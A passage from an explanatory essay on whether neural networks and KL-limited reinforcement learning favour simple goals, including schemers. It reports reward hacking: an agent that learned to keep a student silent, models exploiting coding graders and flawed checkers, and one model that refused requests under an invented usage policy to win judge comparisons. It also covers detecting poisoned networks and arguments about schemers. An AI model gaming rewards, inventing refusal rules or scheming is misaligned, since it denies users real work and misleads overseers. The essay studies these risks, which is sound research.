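The minimum is over all networks that compute f, θ is the list of weights, and ‖θ‖ₚᵖ is the sum of their absolute values raised to the power p. When p = 2, this is the sum of the squared weights, which ordinary weight decay keeps small. ~ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as K(f) grows.

To prove that the weights can't be much smaller than this, Musat turns a network into a program. Each non-zero weight adds at least δᵖ to the sum, so the left side is at least n, the number of non-zero weights. After removing useless units, we can specify each weight's position in about log₂ n bits and its value in a few more. The function therefore has a program of roughly n log₂ n bits, so n must be at least about K(f) / log₂ K(f).

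The other half of the proof turns a program into a network. The network encodes the program in the positions of the non-zero weights in a large table, where every weight is either 0 or δ. A small circuit reads the table, and the rest of the network runs the program. Since each position in a large table carries many bits, the network needs fewer non-zero weights than the program has bits.

The equivalence becomes accurate only slowly as K grows. For a function with K = 1,000,000, the formula gives about 50,000 non-zero weights, but the table in Musat's construction would have about 375,000. The theorem can't be used to distinguish differences much smaller than this gap. If one goal made the whole program 50 bits shorter, which was one of Carlsmith's estimates of what a schemer might save, the formula would change by only two or three weights, so the theorem doesn't establish which of two such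 goals has the smaller network.

Training also doesn't necessarily find the smallest network. Musat proves that a network which minimises the training error plus a suitable weight penalty compresses the data almost as well as the best hypothesis under a program-length prior. But the proof applies to the global minimum, and Musat doesn't analyse how training proceeds. No algorithm can always find that minimum. If an algorithm could find the smallest network that prints any given string, we could use the network's size to compute a lower bound on K that grows without limit, which the Berry-paradox argument rules out.

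Picking the smallest network also differs from weighting all networks by length. In the earlier example, a trillion schemers together outweigh one honest model with a shorter goal. A learner that picks the shortest program would choose the honest model, however many longer alternatives there are. Hubinger's argument about schemers depends on something closer to the full prior.

Musat found no such prior in random weights. If we draw the weights of ever larger networks independently, and the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the chance of drawing a network with small weights tends to zero. If that number stays finite, almost no network ever produces any output. Musat leaves open whether the first case might still give a sensible prior over programs. Mingard and colleagues had more positive results, but for networks without loops.

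Ebtekar and colleagues mention a similar result by Jacot, which relates the size of the weights in another kind of network to the smallest circuit that computes the same function. They add that it isn't clear whether practical training minimises that measure of size. Circuit size also differs from program length, because a short program that runs for a long time may need a huge circuit. A bias towards small circuits would therefore count against schemers if, as defenders of the simplicity argument suggest, they are simpler but slower than honest models.

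### Where networks and short programs disagree

Parity has a very short program but can be hard for neural networks to learn. Its value depends on whether an odd number of certain input bits are 1. Specifying which 20 of 40 input bits are relevant takes about 37 bits of information. Each labelled example rules out about half of the remaining wrong choices, so a learner that searched through all of them would need only a few dozen examples. According to *Sometimes less is more* (2026), the obstacle for networks is that parity can't be built up from correlations among fewer bits. Even if we know 19 of the 20 relevant bits, both answers are still equally likely, so gradient descent has no partial solution to improve.

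Other measures of simplicity fit this behaviour better. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) uses sensitivity, which measures how often changing one input bit changes the answer. It reports that transformers tend to learn functions with low sensitivity, and that this tendency can stop them from learning the right function when their inputs contain errors. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) argues that description length is hard to measure for networks and uses the degree of a polynomial instead. Parity has the highest possible sensitivity for its relevant bits, and any polynomial that computes it has a degree of at least the number of those bits. Parity is therefore very complex by both measures, even though a short program can compute it.

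We can also let the network define the code. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, train a network on growing amounts of data and add up the extra bits its predictions require before it has learned a pattern, compared with afterwards. They use this total as the pattern's description length, L. By this measure, a pattern is simple if the network learns it from few examples.

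They then predict which of several patterns a network will use after N examples. It should be the one with the smallest value of

L + N × (average bits per example to encode the answers).

A pattern with a longer description becomes worthwhile once its better predictions have saved as many bits as the longer description adds. For instance, if the description is 1,000 bits longer and the predictions save a tenth of a bit per example, the network should switch to that pattern after 10,000 examples.

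To test this, Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell small digits from large ones in images with two clues besides the digit's shape. The digit's colour was easy to use but unreliable, and a watermark was drawn from a bank of patterns that the network had to memorise. With little data, networks relied on colour rather than shape. In a separate set-up, they used shape at first and switched to watermarks when they had more data. They needed more data to switch when the bank of watermarks was larger. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

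The prediction is impressive because Marty and colleagues measured each pattern separately before seeing which one a network would favour. But L depends on the architecture and training method, so the result doesn't show that networks favour short programs in a language such as Python.

If a schemer and an honest model give the same answers throughout training, more data can't separate them, so only the difference in L matters. Researchers can't measure L for behaviour that never appears in the data, so they would have to create examples of it.

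A bias towards short descriptions can favour the wrong rule when the right one is available. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways for a language model to solve nested problems: with all its earlier work in context, or with only the current subproblem. A model with the full context can learn to copy an intermediate value that happens to equal the final answer in every training problem, which is a shorter rule than working the answer out. With enough data, both methods did well on problems like those in training. On somewhat longer problems, the model with the full context failed, while the restricted one remained accurate.

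Yang and colleagues also state a standard bound that explains both results. If a learner picks the shortest rule that fits n random examples, its error rate on similar examples is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

(k × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n,

where k is the length of the true rule in bits. For a 1,000-bit rule, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.01, this is 0.7%. The bound holds whether the learner finds the true rule or a shortcut, and it doesn't cover examples of a kind that training never included.

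### Drawing a language model at random

Belrose argued that the right calculation would use the distribution from which developers draw initial parameters, and has since helped to attempt it. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) start from a trained network and estimate how much of the surrounding parameter space contains networks that behave almost identically. They count a nearby network as equivalent if its average KL divergence from the original is below 0.01 nats on a sample of inputs. They move away from the original in random directions, measure how far they can go in each before passing that limit, and combine the distances to estimate the volume of the region.

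For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, the estimated probability that a random draw lands in this region is about 1 in 10^360,000,000, which corresponds to a description length of about 1.2 billion bits. Saving the whole model as 31 million 32-bit numbers takes only about 1 billion bits, so the estimate is clearly not close to the model's Kolmogorov complexity.

One reason may be that the method tends to underestimate volume. A few directions in which the region extends very far can account for most of its volume, and random directions usually miss them. Scherlis and Belrose reduce this problem by sampling more often from directions in which the network's behaviour changes slowly, but they don't know how accurate their estimates are.

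Comparisons between networks may be more reliable. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier normally and a second, "poisoned" one that also got its training images right but learned to make mistakes on a separate set. The poisoned network ended up in a smaller region, as we would expect if its behaviour takes more bits to describe. They could detect the difference even on images that didn't come from the poisoned set. They hope such methods will eventually help detect scheming and other hidden behaviour. However, a model that switches its behaviour only after a rare event might differ much less from a normal one than a network that fails on many ordinary images.

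The volume around one network is also only part of the total for a behaviour. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that each region of good solutions can be small as long as there are many of them. The same applies to goals, so comparing schemers with honest models would mean adding up every region that produces each kind, including regions far from any network that researchers have trained.

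### Measuring the preference for a goal

The length of a goal in a bare programming language may be the wrong measure for a pretrained language model. Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring length from an "information vantage point", which counts only the bits a program needs when it can look up everything the learner already has. For example, the phrase "Text of Hamlet" specifies the whole play to someone who has memorised it. A pretrained model's vantage point could include its training data or its weights.

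This partly answers the objection about the choice of language, because the learner can look up an interpreter for any language it already has. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that another predictor can outperform Solomonoff induction from a given vantage point by at most the extra information its code contains about the data, plus a constant. But the result applies to an ideal predictor, not trained networks, and it gives no way to choose between two goals that have led to the same behaviour so far.

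Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples, offers a practical way to measure how much description a behaviour needs when the model is already given. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) limits this training to some of the model's parameters. Gemma3-27b, a language model with 27 billion parameters, has a known tendency to produce text expressing emotional distress. Changing 5% of its parameters was enough to bring this out about as strongly as changing all of them. Training it to answer English questions in Greek, or to mention birds in almost every sentence, required changing at least 25%.

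This seems to be the closest anyone has come to ranking a large model's behaviours by how much it takes to specify them, and the ranking doesn't follow the length of the behaviours' descriptions in ordinary language. "Answer in Greek" is a very short instruction for a model that knows Greek, yet it required changes to more parameters than the distressed text did. The method is also very coarse. Five per cent of the model is more than a billion parameters, while the arguments about scheming concern differences of perhaps 7 or 50 bits.

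*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes a way to estimate, in bits, how much information a model absorbs during fine-tuning. The method adds up the model's prediction loss on each new example as it trains, then subtracts the finished model's total loss on the same examples. Marty and colleagues use this quantity for L. Researchers could use it to tell whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already had or teaches it a new one, and to compare the bits needed to instil different goals. However, a goal that takes few bits to add by fine-tuning isn't necessarily one that ordinary training would produce.

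To test the strongest claim, researchers would have to measure how often training leads to each goal. They could design a task in which two goals reward the same behaviour during training but lead to different behaviour afterwards, and choose the language for measuring the goals' lengths in advance. They would then train many models from different random starts and count how many pursue each goal in new situations. They could also lengthen one goal a few bits at a time to check whether each extra bit halves its frequency relative to the other. If one goal needs three more bits, a program-length prior predicts odds of 8 to 1, so about 100 of 900 models would have the longer goal. With ten more bits, about one model in 1,000 would have it.

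Such a test is feasible for small models, but training hundreds of large language models from scratch would be extremely expensive. Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating what share of initial parameters leads to a given behaviour after training, which would be almost exactly the probability that SGD produces it. They think a mathematical description of how small changes in the initial parameters affect the trained network might make this possible, but they haven't done it. Even then, researchers would need a reliable way to recognise a model's goal from its behaviour or its parameters.

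The theorem on KL limits assumes less than this, because researchers can read the probability of a simple course of action directly from the base model, without knowing how its training weighted different goals.

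## Whether reinforcement learning finds and exploits simple behaviour

A base model may give a simple, unwanted behaviour enough probability that an agent kept close to the base model could still adopt it, but the agent has to find that behaviour in training. Cohen and colleagues looked for an example of this using Mixtral-8x7B, a language model close to the state of the art in 2024.

### A teacher that says nothing

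The agent writes a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral writes the student's. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier scores the reply from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the agent receives that score as its reward. The episode ends when the transcript reaches 256 tokens. Good teachers may tend to have cheerful students, but cheerful students should not be a teacher's only goal.

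Mixtral also serves as the base policy, by predicting what the teacher would write. Cohen and colleagues first tried a fixed penalty on KL divergence, the usual method for language models, but couldn't find a value that worked. Once the agent found a high-scoring strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty. With a penalty large enough to prevent this, the agent never started learning. They therefore built a KL budget into the agent. At each token, its network proposes new probabilities and sets how much of the remaining budget to use. The software then mixes the proposed probabilities with Mixtral's in the proportion that uses that amount. Over the first half of training, they raised the budget from zero to its final value of 10 or 20 nats per episode.

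They trained three agents with 20 nats and four with 10 nats, then discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others. That is reasonable when studying what well-trained agents do, but an estimate of how reliably training finds an exploit should include the discarded run, which was one of seven.

The other agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher is silent, the student soon falls silent too. An empty reply counts as neutral and scores 0.5, and the agent collects a score for every reply, so it gains by fitting many empty exchanges into the transcript. The 20-nat agents also removed the blank lines between turns to fit in more exchanges. The 10-nat agents had too small a budget to do this or to keep the student reliably silent, but they still used almost all of it to move towards silence.

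Most of the penalty came from the first few empty turns. After those, Mixtral assigned high probability to more silence, so staying silent added very little to the penalty. The switch in the proof of Theorem 1 follows the same pattern.

Cohen and colleagues also retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens instead of 256, with the same total KL budgets. The 10-nat agents left about the same share of their turns empty as before, and the 20-nat agents left a larger share empty. The 20-nat agents in 512-token episodes had the same average budget per token as the 10-nat agents in 256-token episodes, but they left a larger share of their turns empty. This supports the advice to watch total KL divergence rather than the average per token.

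Finally, they had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare pairs of transcripts. If two agents were equally good, each would win half the time.

| Comparison | Wins on quality | Wins on complexity or unpredictability |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The margins of error are between 2 and 5 percentage points, so the results clearly differ from 50%. More optimisation made the teacher worse and simpler.

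### The argument from one in 22,000

Cohen and colleagues argue that the agent moved further from real teachers than from Mixtral. With 10 nats, an agent can always do something only if Mixtral would do it at least about once in 22,000 times (e¹⁰). They find it implausible that a teacher would repeatedly say nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, Mixtral overestimates how often teachers are silent, and the agent exploits the error.

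The figure of 22,000 applies only if the agent is silent every time, and the 10-nat agents managed this only in part. If an agent fell into persistent silence in half of its episodes, a budget of 10 nats would imply only that Mixtral gives such silence a probability of at least 1 in 2 billion. For a 20-nat agent that always falls into it, the minimum is 1 in 485 million. It is much harder to be sure that real conversations of this kind are rarer than these minimums.

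Mixtral also learned from written text rather than recordings of lessons. Blank worksheets, templates and badly copied web pages may well contain speaker labels with nothing after them. If so, Mixtral's predictions may match its training data, and that data may be a poor record of how teachers behave. Researchers could check this by repeating the experiment with a model whose training data is public and counting the transcripts with empty speaker labels. Either explanation gives an engineer less reason to trust the base policy.

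### How much of the theorem the experiment tests

Budgets of 10 and 20 nats are about 14 and 29 bits, compared with 360 bits in the earlier illustration of Theorem 1. In ordinary text, 29 bits is less than four characters. Specifying the optimiser in the proof might take fewer bits with a pretrained model than with a bare programming language, but it's very unlikely that these agents learned anything like it.

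The agents in the experiment learned to stay silent, which is simple behaviour whether or not it earns a high reward. Cohen and colleagues concede that the experiment therefore doesn't verify the third of the four steps in their argument, that policies earning nearly the maximum reward have short descriptions. This step connects the theorem to capable AI systems, because it implies that even an elaborate plan has a short description if the goal behind it does.

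They also think silence is probably the best policy for this reward, but whether it is depends on details they don't report. Suppose an empty exchange takes 8 tokens, and one in which both speakers say something brief and cheerful takes 14. A 256-token transcript then has room for 32 empty exchanges, worth 16 points, or 18 cheerful ones, worth up to 18. These token counts are invented, but they show that silence could be the best policy available to the agents without being the best overall.

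The experiment also has no trigger. The agents start moving towards silence at once instead of waiting for an unprecedented event, so the experiment doesn't test whether such an event makes a switch simpler to specify. Silence is also easy to find by trial and error, because each empty turn leaves room for another scored reply and so improves the reward a little.

Cohen and colleagues say that both the base model and the training were too weak to test the theory directly. The experiment is still good evidence for the narrower claim that an agent with a small KL budget can find a simple pattern, use the budget early to adopt it, and keep it up for the rest of the episode.

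### Over-optimisation of learned rewards

Researchers had already measured how agents exploit flawed rewards. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and tracked the score from the large one, which they called the gold score. It rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that the gold score followed

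- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one the smaller reward model scores highest;
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the smaller reward model. The gain falls back to zero at four times the KL divergence at which it peaks under the first formula, and at about 7.4 times under the second. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using values of n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000 (about 10 nats).

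Cohen and colleagues suggest that their theory helps explain these results. It may, but errors in the reward model are enough to cause over-optimisation without a lasting switch to a new policy. Over-optimisation still occurs in best-of-n sampling, which only returns answers generated by the base policy.

Gao and colleagues show that if the smaller model's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would keep rising as the smaller model's score rose. Heavy-tailed errors could explain why it falls instead, but Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they measured were consistent with light tails. Systematic errors, such as overrating long answers, are a more likely cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn from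 preferences without a separate reward model. It also found that models with smaller KL budgets relied more on simple features such as length. This fits the idea that a tight budget pushes an agent towards exploits that are easy to specify, although smaller models also relied more on simple features.

Gao and colleagues also tested a KL penalty. For a given divergence from the starting policy, the penalty raised the smaller model's score but not the gold score, so its effect was much like stopping training early. They warned that this might depend on their training settings. They also noted that a very small but well-targeted change could alter behaviour substantially with little KL divergence. Theorem 1, proved later, is a similar result for an ideal learner.

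### Exploits under a KL penalty since 2025

Later work has mostly found that a KL penalty doesn't separate useful changes from exploits. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a judge that scored its answers without reasoning first. They ran the training without a KL penalty and with four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. Scores from a stronger judge showed similar exploitation in every case.

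When Liu and colleagues used reasoning judges and no KL penalty, one model found a simple exploit. It refused the request, invented a usage policy that forbade it, and added a note that the refusal was appropriate. This template works for almost any request, and it won about 90% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark with GPT-4.1 as judge. They didn't measure how many nats the template would require, so we can't tell whether a total limit of 10 or 20 nats would have allowed it.

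*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained a model on coding tasks, and it learned to exploit its grader 49.8% of the time. A heavier KL penalty reduced this, but mainly by blocking learning, since accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) placed models in simulated systems of rules with loopholes, where a KL penalty changed their behaviour only slightly. A strong enough penalty can evidently stop an exploit, but it may also prevent most of the intended learning.

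Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how large a KL budget the data can support. In their model, the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A policy with a budget of K nats, trained on M comparisons between answers, can raise the average true reward by at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

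where p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given question. Even if p is 1, 300,000 comparisons support only about 13 nats. Any further budget can't raise this limit, but it leaves more room to exploit errors. Doubling the data adds just 0.7 nats.

They tested the formula with 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable true reward grew roughly with the square root of log M, though log M itself fitted almost as well in several cases. They selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model instead of training one by reinforcement learning.

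A budget of 13 nats is far below the 250 nats that the switch required in the earlier illustration of Theorem 1. But Aouad and colleagues' limit applies to a single answer. An agent that writes 20 answers in one episode, with 13 nats for each, has 260 nats in total. If it can use all 260 at one moment, the per-answer limit no longer rules out the switch.

### One wrong answer or sixty-four

None of these studies varied how simple an exploit was. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) comes closest, with an experiment small enough to calculate every probability exactly. A tiny network answers 64 multiplication questions, and a flawed checker accepts the right answer and one wrong answer to each. In one version, the wrong answer is the same for all 64 questions, so one short rule exploits the checker every time. In another, each question has its own wrong answer, so a full exploit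 needs a list of 64 answers.

Before reinforcement learning, the wrong answers made up 12.8% of the probability on accepted answers, averaged over questions. Training reduced this share to 2.5% with separate wrong answers and raised it to 16.0% with a shared one, though those shared-answer runs ranged from 2% to 56%. The difference was much larger with GRPO, a common method that compares several sampled answers to the same question. The share fell by about 10 percentage points with separate wrong answers and rose by 66 with a shared one.

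Li and colleagues trace this to the network's shared parameters. When a wrong answer is accepted on one question, the network becomes more likely to give it on the others, and when it is rejected, less likely. The effect disappeared when they gave each question its own copy of the network. So training can favour an exploit that works everywhere because the reward reinforces it more often, and description length isn't needed to explain this. In another version, the network initially gave the wrong answer similar probability on every question, and training suppressed that answer even when it was accepted on half of them.

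The result also shows how training can depart from the optimum that theorems describe. At the exact optimum under a KL penalty, two answers with the same reward keep the relative odds they had in the base policy, so the wrong answers' share wouldn't change. Real training sometimes raised this share and sometimes lowered it, depending partly on the step size. A strong KL penalty brought the share back to its starting value. With separate wrong answers, this reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because training without the penalty had almost eliminated those answers.

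### Whether developers still use a KL limit

Theorem 1 applies only to agents with a KL limit. It is no longer safe to assume that all cutting-edge language models have one, although Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they did.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes a KL penalty as typical when the reward comes from a model of human preferences. The penalty discourages divergence from a base policy, which is often a model already fine-tuned on example answers. It has become less standard for tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two projects from 2025 that trained models to reason without any KL penalty. One team argued that a large divergence from the initial model is acceptable if it supports better reasoning. Li and colleagues describe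 training with little or no KL term as common, and Liu and colleagues left it out by default because it didn't improve their results.

Some methods keep a KL term but change what it measures. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, penalises divergence from the recent copy of the agent that generated the training data, with no separate base policy. This limits the size of each update, but many small updates can still move the agent far from where it began. Other developers periodically replace the base policy with the current agent. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, if each round of training reaches its optimum, k rounds with penalty λ give the same policy as one round with penalty λ/k. In its experiments, though, resetting the base policy led to a higher true reward than using a weaker penalty.

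These works cover published methods and don't document how companies trained the newest commercial models. Where developers have dropped the KL limit, Theorem 1 doesn't describe their systems, but those systems have also lost whatever protection the limit gave. The theorem is still relevant to proposals to restore the limit, because it implies that the total KL divergence over a whole episode would have to be small.

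### An experiment that would test the theorem

To test the theorem, researchers would have to measure how a behaviour's KL divergence from the base policy changes with the lengths of the descriptions of the behaviour and the event that triggers it. They could do much of this without reinforcement learning, because when an agent follows a fixed course of action, the divergence is the negative logarithm of the probability that the base policy gives to those actions.

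Researchers could choose a language for measuring description lengths, then train small language models on the records of an artificial demonstrator whose rules they know, leaving certain events out of the data. They would then make one of the missing events happen, follow it with something the demonstrator never does, such as repeating a block of random symbols, and record the model's probabilities. With an alphabet of 1,024 symbols, each symbol in the block takes 10 bits, or about 7 nats, to describe. For a learner like ξ, a repeated block of four symbols should add at most about 28 nats plus a fixed amount to the total log loss, whether it appears ten times or a thousand. If the model never learns the pattern, the loss will keep growing with every repetition.

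Language models are good at continuing repeated patterns, so many would probably pass this part. The test of the trigger is harder to pass. Researchers could compare the penalty for the same switch after new events that take 10, 20 or 40 bits to describe, and at ordinary moments when nothing new has happened. Theorem 1 gives only an upper limit, but its proof suggests that the penalty should be smallest just after a simple new event. With ten times as much training data, that penalty should hardly change, while the penalty at ordinary moments should rise slightly. If the penalty is the same in every case, the model tends to continue whatever pattern it sees, and novelty matters little.

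A board game could test the unverified third step. Suppose the base model learns from weak players, and after the trigger a player's moves become perfect. The goal of winning has a short description, although the moves may look complicated. ξ should soon assign each further perfect move a probability close to one. A network that can't work out the perfect moves will keep giving them low probability, so the probability of the whole sequence will fall steadily as the game gets longer. As a control, researchers could use arbitrary moves that are equally improbable at first. Repeating the test with stronger base models would show whether optimal behaviour becomes more probable as ability grows, which is the most important question for future systems.

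Once researchers have measured how much information it takes to specify a behaviour, the last step would be to train many agents by reinforcement learning, with budgets just above and just below that amount, and count how many adopt the behaviour. They could reward the first few steps in one version and only the complete behaviour in another. If agents with enough budget succeed only in the first version, the difficulty of exploration is protecting the designers, and better exploration would remove that protection.
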